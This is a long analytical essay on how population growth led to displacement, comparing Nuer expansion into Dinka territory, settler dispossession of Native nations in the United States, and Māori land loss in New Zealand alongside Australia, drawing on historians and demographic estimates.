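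A young Dinka man whose family had lost its pasture may have had few alternatives to joining the Nuer through marriage or initiation. *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* (Johnson 1982) describes conflict during the first conquest of Dinka territory, followed by the assimilation of individual Dinka. A report from an Egyptian expedition of 1839 and 1840 describes the eastern Dinka as constantly at war with the Nuer and afraid of them. Stringham's evidence shows that recruitment accounted for much of the Nuer expansion, but it doesn't rule out that violence gave people a reason to join.

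Absorption also changed the Nuer. Eastern communities had held together through ideas of common descent, which meant less once most young men had been born to other peoples. By the 1860s the eastern confederations were fighting among themselves, and many initiates ignored the ritual leaders who had once settled disputes. From the 1870s a Nuer prophet of a Dinka divinity reunited some of them and built a shrine in the style of his Dinka predecessors. The people who ended up with the land called themselves Nuer, but their religion and ancestry were partly Dinka.

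### The flood of 1820

The Nuer were also lucky with the weather. Stringham describes an exceptional flood that struck the eastern Padang around 1820, after heavy rain over Ethiopia. It drowned their crops and sickened their cattle. Many people died, and raiders from the Shilluk, a neighbouring people with large canoes, carried off women and children. Survivors fled to higher ground. Because they had been unable to hold proper funeral rites, they feared the dead and avoided many of their old pastures for decades.

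The flood spared the Nuer, who lived further west. In the same years, a drought near the Nile's southern sources left the Bahr el-Jebel, the branch that separated the Nuer from the Padang, shallow enough to wade. Nuer families whose pastures had flooded or become crowded began to cross in the early 1820s, often one cattle camp at a time. They seem to have moved into land where the population had already fallen, as newcomers did in northern Europe some 5,000 years ago.

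This is a serious problem for any purely cultural explanation, because a herding people with ordinary marriage payments could also have taken empty pasture. But the flood can't explain everything, because some Padang had returned to the plains by 1828 and the newcomers had to deal with them. The flood also doesn't explain why the Nuer settlers did not become Dinka, even though small groups of migrants in the region usually took on the language and identity of their hosts.

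The Dinka were many separate groups, and comparing them helps to distinguish the effects of the flood from those of the initiation rite. The Bor and Twic East, whom the flood had spared, lost no territory in the nineteenth century, and neither did two northern Padang groups that had largely escaped it. But the Ciec, a western Dinka group outside the flooded area, lost land while they had no comparable rite. They then adopted their own markings and kept their remaining land. The Agar Dinka, who also used a pattern of six lines, absorbed thousands of children of Nuer men and gained some Nuer land.

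These comparisons suggest that the flood and the rite both mattered. How much each mattered is uncertain, because the comparisons involve only a handful of groups, which also differed in location, in numbers and in which Nuer they faced. They are still more informative than comparing the Nuer as a whole with the Dinka as a whole. They also show that a cultural advantage can be short-lived. The rite worked well against people who lacked it, but neighbours could copy it within a generation or so, and the Nuer then lost their advantage.

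The environment may also have made the Nuer better organized for raiding, according to an argument by Glickman mentioned in *A journey made them*. Large gatherings at permanent water, for instance, would have brought many fighting men together just when the ground was dry enough to march. Wider kin alliances might then have resulted as much from where water was as from Nuer beliefs about their ancestors.

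### How separate the two peoples were

The Nuer and Dinka were less distinct than the idea of a contest between two cultures requires. Johnson found that kinship ties formed across the boundary. Some Nuer sections came to have closer relations with neighbouring Dinka than with more distant Nuer, so their raids became more selective. According to Stringham, Nuer speakers did not regard everyone who spoke their language as part of one political or moral community. "Dinka" came into general use for all the groups now called by that name only in the twentieth century.

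Much of the picture of the Nuer and Dinka as hostile nations comes from Evans-Pritchard, who gathered his material in the early 1930s. By then the Anglo-Egyptian administration was trying to separate the two into distinct political units, a policy that sharpened some local tensions. Johnson concludes that the model of opposition needs revising in light of the longer history. *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer* goes further and calls Evans-Pritchard's classic book more an interpretation than a description. Both criticisms weaken Sahlins's theory, in which the Nuer unite against outsiders.

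The population and land figures are also rough. Evans-Pritchard estimated that there were about 300,000 Nuer, 180,000 of them on 26,000 square miles east of the Nile. Kelly's total of 35,000 square miles leaves 9,000 for the other 120,000 people, or about 13 per square mile. But Evans-Pritchard thought the west was probably no more densely settled than the east, where he put the density at about seven. At least one of these figures must be far wrong. This makes any precise calculation of Nuer growth unreliable, but it doesn't cast doubt on a large expansion.

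Oral history has weaknesses too. Stringham interviewed elders in 2012 and 2013, nearly two centuries after the first crossings. Many came from communities that the migrants had founded, and people who descend from both sides have a reason to favor a story of alliance and marriage. He could compare their accounts with thousands of personal names and with lists of initiation groups that earlier visitors had written down, but these are better evidence of dates and movements than of motives.

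### The end of the expansion

British-led forces finally defeated the eastern Nuer in 1920, and herders could not hold out against machine guns and aircraft. Colonial rule stopped further Nuer conquest, so nobody can know whether the Nuer would otherwise have taken the rest of the Dinka's land.

There are signs that they might not have. Kelly's period of expansion ends in 1890, before the Anglo-Egyptian administration arrived, and Johnson describes religious leaders who were deliberately building a mixed Nuer and Dinka community by the end of the century. Feyissa (2006), in *Decentralisation as Ethnic Closure*, reports that after the Nuer's first violent advance into Anuak territory, further east in what is now western Ethiopia, they turned largely to social ties and exchange to gain access to land and water. If bridewealth alone had driven the expansion, the demand for cattle should have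 kept them fighting as long as they could win.

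## Settlers and Native peoples in the United States

The settlers of North America multiplied so fast that they became a standard example in the study of population. In *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, People of Countries, Etc* (1751), Benjamin Franklin put the English population of the colonies at more than a million, though he thought barely 80,000 people had come by sea. He supposed this population would double every 25 years. The economist Thomas Malthus later reported that the population of the United States had doubled in 25 years, and he took this as the rate at which people multiply when nothing holds them back.

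A population that doubles in 25 years grows by about 2.8% a year, since 1.028²⁵ ≈ 2. That is well above the average of 1.6% that Gurven and Davison found across ten living small-scale populations. It is also probably faster than the Nuer grew, even counting all the Dinka who joined them.

Franklin argued that when people can easily support a family, more of them marry, and they marry younger. Land was cheap in the colonies, so a farm labourer could soon save enough to buy some. If this explanation is right, the settlers' population growth was partly a result of displacement as well as a cause of it. Taking land from Native nations allowed settlers to marry early, and their children then wanted farms of their own. Franklin's explanation also suggests that English culture was not the main reason for the growth, because people with much the same customs multiplied more slowly in England.

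### Births and immigration

Franklin's figures are roughly consistent. At 2.8% a year, 80,000 people become a million in about 91 years, and by his account the English had been in North America for little more than a century. But *Causes and consequences of population growth* says he very likely underestimated immigration. If 160,000 people had come, births would have needed to exceed deaths by only about 2% a year over the same 91 years. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because this calculation assumes everyone arrived at the start, and later immigrants had less time to multiply. Births were probably still the main source of growth.

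The federal census counted 3.9 million people in 1790, 12.9 million in 1830, 31.4 million in 1860 and 62.9 million in 1890. The population grew sixteenfold in a century, doubling about every 25 years, as Malthus's rule would predict. The totals include Black Americans, most of whom were enslaved until the 1860s. The nearly 700,000 people enslaved in 1790 had no say in the settler society their labour helped to build.

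Immigration contributed more to population growth as the century went on. White women had about seven children on average in 1800, but about four by 1890. Few immigrants came before 1820, and about 15 million came between then and 1890. More than five million arrived in the 1880s, while the population rose by less than 13 million. Even so, population growth slowed to about 2.3% a year in that decade.

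The Native population of what is now the mainland United States fell between 1492 and 1900. Estimates for 1492 vary enormously. The demographer Russell Thornton put the population at more than five million, while others have argued for a fraction of that. Thornton estimated about 600,000 for 1800, and the 1900 census counted about 237,000, close to the lowest point.

In 1800 there was roughly one Native person for every nine other people in the country, and by 1900 there was one for every 320. Most of this change came from growth in the non-Native population. If the Native population had stayed at 600,000, the ratio would still have fallen to one for every 126. But settler growth alone doesn't explain why the Native population fell by three fifths in a century or why Native nations lost nearly all their land.

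### Explosive colonization

Births also can't explain how quickly settlers filled particular places. Illinois grew from about 157,000 people in 1830 to 476,000 in 1840, or nearly 12% a year, which is faster than any population grows through births. The historian James Belich, in *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), calls such surges explosive colonization and traces them across the American West and Britain's settler colonies, from Canada to New Zealand. English had about 12 million speakers worldwide in 1780 and 200 million by 1930.

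Before the nineteenth century, settlement had mostly been slow, and settlers often lived in close relationship with Indigenous peoples, as Jesson (2010) explains in a review of Belich's book. Then canals, steamships and railways made it possible to move people, goods and money across oceans and mountains on a much larger scale. Attitudes to emigration also changed. According to another reviewer, Richards (2010), Belich dates this change to the years after 1815, when a flood of promotional writing helped make emigration attractive to millions of people.

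Settlement then created its own boom. Banks and investors in the older regions lent money for roads, towns and farms, and imports far exceeded exports. According to Australian Book Review, the people who sold shovels got rich, along with bankers, surveyors and contractors. Progressive Economics Forum's *Cyclonic Booms, Inevitable Busts, Staples to the Rescue* notes that Belich compared the process to pyramid selling. A boom usually lasted 15 to 20 years and ended in a crash. The settlers who stayed saved themselves by selling grain, meat, cotton or timber to cities in the eastern United States and Britain. Belich calls this export rescue.

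Richards admires the book but doubts parts of this theory. He finds the idea that growth caused growth close to a tautology, and he thinks settlers were looking for something to export from the beginning. He also objects that Belich says little about Malthus, since mass emigration began just as Europe's population was growing faster than at any other time in its modern history. Richards is probably right that mass emigration required high birth rates in Britain, but they don't explain why so many people went to Illinois in one decade instead of another.

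A Native nation in Illinois faced people and money from a large part of the Atlantic world, and could not have matched them by raising its birth rate. Much of the settlers' advantage came from steamships and credit, which had little to do with how many children they wanted. Belich rejects racial, cultural or institutional superiority as the explanation, but he also gives an important role to a new enthusiasm for emigration, which is a kind of cultural change.

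### How growth turned into loss of land

The United States recognized tribes as nations with rights to their land, and its law allowed only the federal government to buy that land from them. Settlers often squatted on Native land before the government had bought it, cleared fields, and called for soldiers when the owners objected. Because squatters could vote, or soon would, politicians had good reason to give them what they wanted. In 1841 Congress rewarded early arrivals by giving many squatters on public land the first right to buy the plots they had occupied.

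The government usually obtained title to Native land by treaty, often after a war. In 1794 its army defeated an alliance of Native nations in Ohio at the Battle of Fallen Timbers, and the next year their leaders signed away most of what became the state. Ohio had about 45,000 settlers in 1800 and 938,000 by 1830. Where leaders refused to sign, officials sometimes found others who would. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction agreed to give up the nation's land in the Southeast, and the Senate ratified the treaty over the protests of most Cherokee people.

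Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, during a boom in which settlers and speculators were buying up land across the country. The Act let the president offer eastern nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The exchange was legally voluntary, but in 1838 the army rounded up the Cherokee and held them in camps. Of about 16,000 people, 2,000 died in the camps, 1,500 on the journey west and 500 in the months after they arrived, according to *Disease Has Never Been Just Disease for Native Americans* (Ostler, 2020). The United States also forced dozens of other nations to move. In *Historian Examines Native American Genocide, its Legacy, and Survivors*, a profile in Oregon Quarterly, Ostler argues that the country's leaders understood from the start that their "land of opportunity" depended on taking Native land.

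Further west, settlers and hunters also reduced the number of people that Native land could feed. Commercial hunters nearly exterminated the bison, which the nations of the Great Plains lived on. In the logistic model, this lowered those nations' carrying capacity (K) before many farmers had arrived. In the winter of 1863 to 1864, the army deliberately attacked the Navajo's food supply, burning cornfields and peach trees until hunger forced most of them to surrender.

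Allotment, which began with the Dawes Act of 1887, took land from nations that had already moved onto reservations. Officials divided reservations into family farms, typically of 160 acres (65 hectares), and opened the remaining land to settlers. Many Native owners later lost their plots through debt, unpaid taxes or fraud. By a widely used estimate, tribes lost 90 million acres (about 36 million hectares) in this way, roughly two thirds of what they had held in 1887. Settler families were already having far fewer children by then, so rapid births probably did not cause this loss directly.

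#### The scale of the loss

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) measures the total effect by comparing each tribe's earliest documented lands with its present-day lands in the contiguous United States. It draws on treaties, court records and tribes' own archives. Because exact historical boundaries rarely exist, it counts a whole county as part of a tribe's territory if the tribe had land anywhere in it.

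By this method, tribes once had a documented presence on about 7.0 million square kilometres and have a recognized presence on about 427,000 today, a fall of 93.9%. Several tribes often used the same land, so the team also added up each tribe's territory separately, and this total fell by 98.9%. Of the tribes, 42.1% now have no recognized land. The others have an average of 2.6% of their historical area, and half of them have 0.4% or less.

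Counting whole counties probably exaggerates the historical territories relative to modern tribal lands, which have exact boundaries. Gaps in the historical record make the historical territories look smaller, and the modern figure is inflated by large statistical areas in Oklahoma where tribes own only a small part of the land. These problems make the decimal places unreliable, but they seem unlikely to have made a moderate loss look like a loss of more than nine tenths.

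The government also moved people a long way. The average distance between a tribe's historical and present-day lands is 239 km, and the government moved some Modoc people about 2,565 km, from the California-Oregon border to Oklahoma. Farrell and colleagues found that present-day lands have nearly two more days a year above 38°C than the old ones and 23% less rain and snow. They are also 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. For farming, the results were mixed, since the present-day lands are lower and less rugged but drier. Although settlers wanted good farmland, tribes also lost mountain land, much of which is now federal property.

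### The dispute over disease

Historians agree that infectious disease was decisive in the decline of Native populations, but they disagree about why it killed so many people and why the populations did not recover. The historian Alfred Crosby gave an influential answer in 1976 when he described what he called virgin-soil epidemics, in which a disease reaches people who have never encountered it and so have almost no immune defence. Jared Diamond made the idea famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, writing that Native Americans lacked both immunity and genetic resistance.

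Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, objects that "no immunity" can mean three things. People might lack genes that help others survive a disease. They might lack antibodies because they had not caught it as children. Or hunger, exhaustion and stress might have weakened immune systems that would otherwise have worked well. Only in the last case would colonization itself be to blame for the weakness. In 1976, Crosby had given little weight to genes and stressed malnutrition and social chaos, but many later writers dropped those parts of his argument. Jones concludes that we probably can't know how much genes and missing exposure contributed, but that the records clearly show that living conditions affected which groups survived.

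Many deaths had an obvious social cause. In the 1630s William Bradford, a leader of Plymouth colony, described an outbreak on the Connecticut River that he thought killed 950 of 1,000 people. According to *The plague apocalypse is us*, in the magazine American Indian, so many fell ill at once that nobody could make a fire or fetch water. Some of the dead might have lived if anyone had been well enough to nurse them. Care could break down this way in any community where nearly everyone falls ill at once, so the outbreak supports part of Crosby's theory as well as the case against it.

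#### War, slavery and removal

Ostler accepts that virgin-soil epidemics occurred. In 1633 smallpox reduced the Mohegan and Pequot of New England from about 16,000 to 3,000. But he points out that smallpox reached many other places late, and usually along routes colonists had opened. It arrived in the Ohio Valley and around the Great Lakes in 1756 and 1757, more than a century after first contact, when Native men who had fought for the French brought it home.

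Smallpox did not strike the Southeast until 1696. *Contemplating contagion*, a review in Commonplace, describes the historian Paul Kelton's explanation, which centres on the English trade in Native slaves. From about 1659 the Westo, who had English guns, captured people from other nations and sold them in Virginia. The raids drove survivors to crowd together in new places and created steady traffic between communities that had seldom met. Smallpox later spread along the same routes to people already weakened by hunger and war. The slave trade also shifted land between Native nations, as the Cherokee expanded into territory that others had abandoned.

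By 1800 most Native communities in what became the United States had already been exposed to smallpox, so lack of previous contact can't easily explain the high death rates of the nineteenth century. The Cherokee in the army's camps died of dysentery, whooping cough, measles and fevers, probably malaria. These diseases also kill Europeans who have dirty water and too little food. The United States drove the allied Sauk and Mesquakie out of western Illinois in 1832, and they had to move four times. Their population fell from 6,000 in 1832 to 900 in 1869. As Ostler notes, hunger and illness lowered their fertility and killed many infants, so births could not make up for the deaths.

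A single epidemic can't explain a decline that lasts for centuries, because survivors can have children. Europe's population recovered from the Black Death, at a time when nobody was taking its farmland. If the Mohegan and Pequot had grown by 1.6% a year after 1633, they would have returned to 16,000 in about 105 years. At the settlers' rate of 2.8%, it would have taken about 60 years. But in 1637, English soldiers and their allies, including the Mohegan, attacked the Pequot, killed hundreds in one village and enslaved many of the survivors.

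But Ostler goes too far when he says that lack of immunity stopped mattering after the first outbreaks. Smallpox dies out in a small population once everyone has either survived it or died, and children born afterwards have no immunity when it returns. The Mandan of the upper Missouri had smallpox in 1781, and most of them died when it came back in 1837, even though the United States had not removed them. Jones's more cautious conclusion fits such cases better.

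A historian quoted on the publisher's page for *Beyond Germs*, an essay collection Kelton helped edit, says that a generation of scholars significantly overemphasized disease and played down war and the destruction of livelihoods. The evidence from before 1700 may be too thin to settle the matter, but the case for blaming war, removal and hunger is strong for the nineteenth century, when officials counted the people they moved. The cause matters for understanding the role of growth. In Georgia and Illinois, the government removed people who were living on the land, whereas if disease alone had emptied the continent, settlers would merely have multiplied on vacant land, much as the Nuer did after the flood of 1820.

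### Elimination in order to replace

Wolfe's theory of settler colonialism could explain why the United States kept taking land from nations that were already small and poor. In many colonies, Europeans wanted native people to work for them, so they had a reason to keep them there. Settlers in the United States mainly wanted the land. Wolfe argued that access to territory, rather than race or religion, was the primary motive for eliminating native societies.

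Elimination in this sense can happen without killing. Allotment counts, because it aimed to turn members of tribes into individual farmers. Wolfe also pointed out that Americans classified anyone with one Black ancestor as Black, which increased the number of people slaveholders could own, but treated Indians with a white ancestor as less Indian, which reduced the number who could claim tribal land. He called invasion "a structure not an event" because the society settlers built on the land kept excluding native claims long after the fighting ended.

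The theory explains a good deal, but critics think it makes the outcome look inevitable. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, points out that Wolfe and his followers in principle reserve the term "settler colony" for places where settlers became the majority and won independence. French Algeria's large settler population pursued many of the same aims and used extreme violence, but the colony ended with Algerian independence in 1962. If scholars leave out such failures, the remaining cases will all show settlers replacing Native peoples.

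Schayegh also cites critics who say the theory conflates what settlers intended with what they achieved. The historian Frederick Hoxie makes a related complaint in a 2020 letter to The New York Review of Books, that Wolfe's scheme leaves little room for Native people to affect events. The Cherokee rebuilt their government after removal, Ojibwe villagers returned to Minnesota, and Navajo leaders persuaded officials in 1868 to let their people go home. According to *A Structure, Not an Event*, scholars who cite Wolfe without seriously engaging with Indigenous peoples can repeat the elimination they describe.

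These objections leave Wolfe's account of motive mostly intact. Settlers did want the land, and many policies make sense as ways to get it. But a motive does not guarantee success, as the French settlers in Algeria discovered. Ostler and the historian Nancy Shoemaker suggest, in a phrase that Schayegh quotes, that settler colonialism is better described as "a process, not a structure or an event". This description fits the history of the United States better because a process can speed up, stall or reverse.

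### If the government had enforced Native land rights

Even if the United States had kept its treaties, removed squatters and bought land only from nations that freely chose to sell, Native people would have become a small minority. If their numbers had grown by 1% a year from 600,000 in 1800, they would have reached about 1.6 million in 1900, or around 2% of the population.

A growth rate of 1% a year is plausible, because the Cherokee seem to have achieved it before removal. Counts of the eastern Cherokee found about 12,400 people in 1809 and 16,500 in 1835, an increase of 1.1% a year, even though some families moved west during that time. They farmed, had a written constitution and published a newspaper in their own language. Settlers far outnumbered them, but removing them still took an act of Congress, a disputed treaty and several thousand soldiers, so population growth alone was not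 enough to displace them.

The settlers did not need all the land to live. Massachusetts had about 280 people per square mile (108 per square kilometre) in 1890. At that density, the whole population of the United States would have fitted into an area smaller than Texas. This comparison understates the land they needed, because Massachusetts bought much of its food from the West, where farmers grew it on former Native land. But Native nations could also have grown food to sell, or leased land to farmers.

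Enforcing the legal barriers to settlement would have made land more expensive, which would probably also have slowed the settlers' growth. If Franklin was right that cheap land led to early marriage, settlers would have married later and had smaller families. Fewer immigrants would have come, and lenders would have had less to gain from financing new towns. Settler growth was fast partly because the legal barriers were weak, so it would not necessarily have overwhelmed stronger ones.

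The harder objection is that no government could have enforced these rights for long. Britain tried in 1763 by forbidding settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains, but settlers crossed anyway, and resentment of the ban contributed to the American Revolution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson's administration did nothing to protect the Cherokee from the state. Because settlers could vote and most Native people could not, opposing the settlers became politically harder as their population grew.

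Population growth can therefore displace people indirectly, by changing who controls the government. Institutions can do more about this than about displacement through crowding. A court with reliable support from the army, or Native votes in Congress, might have changed the result. New Zealand, where Britain signed a treaty that recognized prior ownership, provides a partial test of how much protection such promises give.

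Even with enforcement, epidemics would have killed many people, and Native nations would probably have ended up with less land than they had in 1800. Some would have sold land to pay debts, and allotment showed how quickly families could lose land once they held it individually and could sell it to much richer neighbours. But there is little reason to think that these nations would have lost more than nine tenths of their land, or that so many would have ended up with none.

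### Recovery

The Native population began to recover soon after 1900. According to Schayegh, death rates fell and birth rates rose from the 1930s and 1940s among Indigenous peoples in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the 2020 census, 3.7 million people in the United States listed American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, and 9.7 million listed it alone or with another race. Even the smaller figure is more than fifteen times the 1900 count, though that count leaves out Alaska.

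Births explain only part of this increase, because the broader figure had been 5.2 million in 2010 and no population nearly doubles in ten years through births alone. The Census Bureau changed how it asked about race and recorded the answers, and more people chose to report Native ancestry. Marriage with outsiders, which Wolfe described as a route to elimination, can add to the Native population when the children identify as Native. After shrinking for centuries, the Native population has grown faster than the rest of the country's population since 1900, and its share of the total rose from about 0.3% that year to at least 1.1% in 2020.

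Tribal governments survived as well. Congress ended allotment in 1934. In the 1950s it adopted a policy called termination, withdrawing recognition from more than a hundred tribes and bands. Native activists fought the policy, and the government had dropped it by 1975, when Congress passed the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act, which let tribes run many federal programmes themselves. The federal government now recognizes more than 570 tribes. The Navajo Reservation, to which the survivors of the army's campaign returned in 1868, had about 170,000 people in 2020.

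Native peoples have not regained most of the land, but some old claims still have legal force. In July 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the Creek Nation in Oklahoma, where the United States had sent the Creek in the 1830s. The ruling concerned who may prosecute crimes there, and private owners kept their land. The reservation covers about three million acres (1.2 million hectares) and includes much of Tulsa.

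## New Zealand and Australia: settlement with and without a treaty

British settlers took most of New Zealand and Australia in the nineteenth century. In New Zealand, Britain first signed a treaty recognizing that the land belonged to Māori, the Polynesian people who had settled the islands by about 1300, while in Australia it signed no treaty and recognized no earlier owner. Comparing the two is therefore a test of how well recognized property rights protect a slower-growing people. Māori kept more of their land than Aboriginal Australians did, and for longer, but by 1920 they owned only about 8% of New Zealand.

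### Two texts of one treaty

Māori chiefs began signing the Treaty of Waitangi on 6 February 1840. British officials sent nine copies around the country, only one of them in English. According to 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024), the Māori and English texts are not exact translations of each other, and more than 500 chiefs signed the Māori text while only around 40 signed the English one.

The chiefs gave the Queen sovereignty in the English text, but in the Māori text they gave her *kawanatanga*, or the right of governance, as the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* explains. In the English version of the second article, which deals with land, the Queen guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wished to keep them. In the Māori version, she promised to uphold their *rangatiratanga*, which Waikato Regional Council's *Meaning of the Treaty*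 describes as the authority that tribes had always had over their lands and treasured possessions.

Both readings of the treaty barred anyone from taking land that Māori wanted to keep. But a tribe that kept its full authority could decide what counted as a sale and who had to agree to it, while one that had only ownership depended on the Queen's government to define ownership fairly.

The second article also gave the Crown pre-emption, the sole right to buy Māori land. This protected Māori from private swindlers but left those who wanted to sell with only one buyer. The people who explained the treaty to the chiefs stressed the Queen's protection and said little about restrictions, according to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*.

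### Outnumbered within twenty years

When the chiefs signed, there were about forty Māori for every settler. NZHistory, a government website, suggests that this dominance may have made many of them more willing to sign. It did not last. Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia, gives these figures:

| Year | Māori | Settlers | Māori share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 98% |
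| 1858 | 56,000 | 59,000 | 49% |
| 1874 | 47,000 | 299,000 | 14% |
| 1886 | 44,000 | 577,000 | 7% |
| 1896 | 42,000 | 701,000 | 6% |

Settlers became the majority around 1858, after their number had grown by about 21% a year since the treaty. If the 2,000 settlers of 1840 had doubled every 25 years, as Malthus's rule predicts, without further immigration, they would have numbered fewer than 10,000 in 1896. Almost all of the 701,000 settlers in that year were later immigrants or their descendants. Many came in the gold rushes of the early 1860s, and more in the 1870s, when the government helped to pay for their passage. As in what Belich calls the explosive colonization of the American West, the Māori faced a rival that could draw on the population of Britain.

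By 1896 the Māori population had almost halved from 80,000, but even at 80,000 it would have been only a tenth of New Zealand's total. Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, attribute the early decline mainly to influenza, measles and other new diseases. They estimate that wars between tribes armed with muskets caused about 700 of the 4,000 Māori deaths a year between 1810 and 1840, though NZHistory calls these wars a major factor in the decline. Māori had quickly taken up pigs and potatoes, which limited hunger and so made infection less dangerous.

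Later in the century, the loss of land was itself one reason the Māori population grew slowly. Pool and Kukutai report that child deaths rose markedly in each region after its people lost land, and took several decades to fall again. In the 1880s a newborn Māori girl could expect to live a little over 20 years, and a newborn settler girl more than 55. Malnutrition and new diseases also lowered Māori fertility.

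The low point also depends on whom officials counted as Māori. Riddell (2000), in *'Improving' the Māori*, notes that census enumerators in 1896 listed 39,854 people as Māori and 5,762 as "half-castes", whom they described as living either as Māori or as settlers. Some of the apparent decline therefore reflects absorption into settler society, or enumerators' judgments about who had been absorbed.

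### Purchase, war and the Native Land Court

By 1860, according to Pool and Kukutai, 65% of New Zealand's land had passed out of Māori ownership, mostly through sales to the Crown. Most of this land was in the South Island, where few Māori lived. In 1848, for example, the government bought a huge block there from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for £2,000, then marked out far smaller reserves than the sellers had expected. The South Island makes up about 56% of the country, so Māori must still have owned roughly four fifths of the North Island in 1860. According to Te Ara's *Māori land ownership in 1860*, they also had a dominant role in farming there, so it would be hard to argue that they lost the North Island because they could not farm it.

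War broke out in 1860 when the governor tried to enforce a purchase at Waitara, on the west coast of the North Island. One chief had agreed to sell, but a more senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi, refused to allow it. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the heartland of a movement that had chosen a Māori king partly to stop land sales. Britain had more than 10,000 soldiers in the country at the height of the fighting. The colonial parliament then passed a law allowing the government to confiscate land in any district where it judged a tribe to be in rebellion. The government took more than a million hectares, including land owned by people who had not fought, and later returned only part of it.

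The Native Land Court did more lasting damage in districts that had stayed out of the war. Parliament created it through laws passed in 1862 and 1865, which also ended pre-emption and let settlers buy directly from Māori. The court decided who owned a block and issued a title valid under English law. Under the 1865 law it usually named no more than ten owners, even where hundreds of people had rights to the land. Many of these owners thought they were holding the land for everyone else, but they could legally mortgage or sell it. Around 1870 settlers acquired the Heretaunga block in Hawke's Bay by getting its ten listed owners to sign one after another. Several of the owners were deeply in debt to storekeepers.

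From 1873 the court had to list every owner. This left fewer people out but made it easier to buy land piecemeal, because a buyer could collect individual shares and then ask the court to mark off a matching piece. The hearings also pushed people to sell. Claimants had to pay for surveys and spend weeks in town, and those who stayed away risked losing their rights to rivals who attended.

Suppose that a hundred people own a block of land in equal shares, and that each year 3% of those who remain have a debt they can pay only by selling. If a sale requires the community's consent, the other 97% can refuse each time and keep the block whole. If the court lets each owner sell separately, about 60% of the block will be gone after thirty years without any confiscation, even though only a few owners sell in any one year.

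Government purchases of Māori land rose again between 1890 and 1920, despite Māori protests. According to figures in a 1911 newspaper, archived in Papers Past, Māori held between 9 and 10 million acres of the North Island in 1895 and 7.4 million (about 3 million hectares) in 1910. That left them with about a quarter of the island. Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau* puts their share of the whole country at around 8% by 1920.

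Māori remained strongest where settlers had least use for the land. In 1921 they still outnumbered settlers in the northern district of Hokianga, while Auckland had less than one Māori for every hundred settlers. Pool and Kukutai attribute the difference to poor soil or bad roads in districts like Hokianga. Foragers in the Rhine-Meuse delta and the Zambian wetlands had no treaty but were protected in a similar way.

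### How a majority rewrote the rules

New Zealand's parliament first met in 1854. Men needed property to vote, and the law did not count a share in tribal land, so few Māori qualified. At first the governor, who answered to London, kept control of Māori affairs. Settler ministers took over during the 1860s, as settlers were becoming the majority. In 1867 parliament gave all Māori men the vote, but only for four of its more than seventy seats. Representation in proportion to population would have given Māori about fifteen.

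This control let settlers change the land rules whenever the existing ones got in their way. Parliament abolished pre-emption in the 1860s, when private buyers wanted land, and restored it in 1894, when the government wanted to buy cheaply. In 1900 Māori politicians won a law that slowed land sales and put councils with Māori majorities in charge of leasing. Five years later parliament replaced the councils with boards on which Māori were a minority.

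The courts gave Māori little protection. In 1847 judges held that the Crown could not end Māori title without the owners' free consent. Thirty years later, when settlers outnumbered Māori by about nine to one, the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". In 1901 Britain's Privy Council, the colony's highest court of appeal, ruled that New Zealand's courts could hear claims based on Māori customary title, but parliament responded with laws that blocked such claims against the Crown.

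In the United States, settlers often got land by breaking the law or pressing the government not to enforce it. New Zealand's settlers did some of this too, but much of the land Māori lost later was lost legally, under statutes that the settlers' own representatives had written. A recognized property right protects its owner much less from a majority that controls the legislature than from other citizens, unless a constitution, an outside power or the minority's own strength restrains that majority.

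Some Māori wanted to sell land, either for cash or to attract settlers who would trade with them, and a permanent ban on sales would have restricted them as well as protected them. Even a scrupulous government would probably have bought much of the South Island. But willing sales don't easily explain the confiscations or the ten-owner rule, because in both cases people lost land they hadn't agreed to sell.

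### Australia without a treaty

Britain founded its first Australian colony at Sydney in 1788 and treated the eastern half of the continent as Crown land. In 1835 the settler John Batman tried to buy a large area around what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal elders. The governor declared the agreement void because, in his view, the land was not theirs to sell. As in New Zealand, only the Crown could grant land to settlers, but in Australia it had no duty to buy the land first.

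Settlers who farmed sheep and cattle took most of the land. They drove their animals beyond the limits of official settlement, and colonial governments later sold them licences and leases for the land they had occupied. According to the historian Raymond Evans, the frontier in Queensland advanced by as much as 300 km a year during the land rush of the early 1860s.

Farming had crossed Europe at about 1 km a year. In the wave-of-advance formula, speed rises with the square root of the growth rate, so a population spreading through births alone would have to grow 90,000 times as fast to move 300 times as fast. The Queensland frontier moved quickly because men with borrowed money could drive flocks across hundreds of kilometres of open country in a season.

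#### Sheep, profit and distant buyers

The historian Mohamed Adhikari (2014), in *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'*, argues that commercial stock farming was especially destructive to foragers. In his account, crop growers displaced people more thoroughly where they settled, but they expanded field by field. Herders who produced mainly for themselves, such as the Khoikhoi of southern Africa, had no reason to keep more animals than they could use, and often took foragers in as clients. Commercial stock farmers sold wool or meat to the world market, so they could profit from almost any amount of extra pasture.

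In Adhikari's account, competition over food and water then led to violence. Livestock fouled waterholes, trampled edible plants and drove away game, while settlers shot much of the rest. Hungry foragers killed sheep and cattle. The farmers were few, scattered, armed and often close to bankruptcy, so they feared every loss and tended to retaliate indiscriminately. Because they needed little labour, they had little economic reason to spare the people whose land they wanted.

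The timing in Australia supports him. In Tasmania, conflict was limited until large-scale grazing began in 1817. Tasmanian farmers began moving to what became Victoria in about 1834. In both places, Aboriginal societies collapsed within about 15 years of the arrival of commercial grazing. In the Cape Colony in southern Africa, where the market for animal products was smaller, the destruction took much longer.

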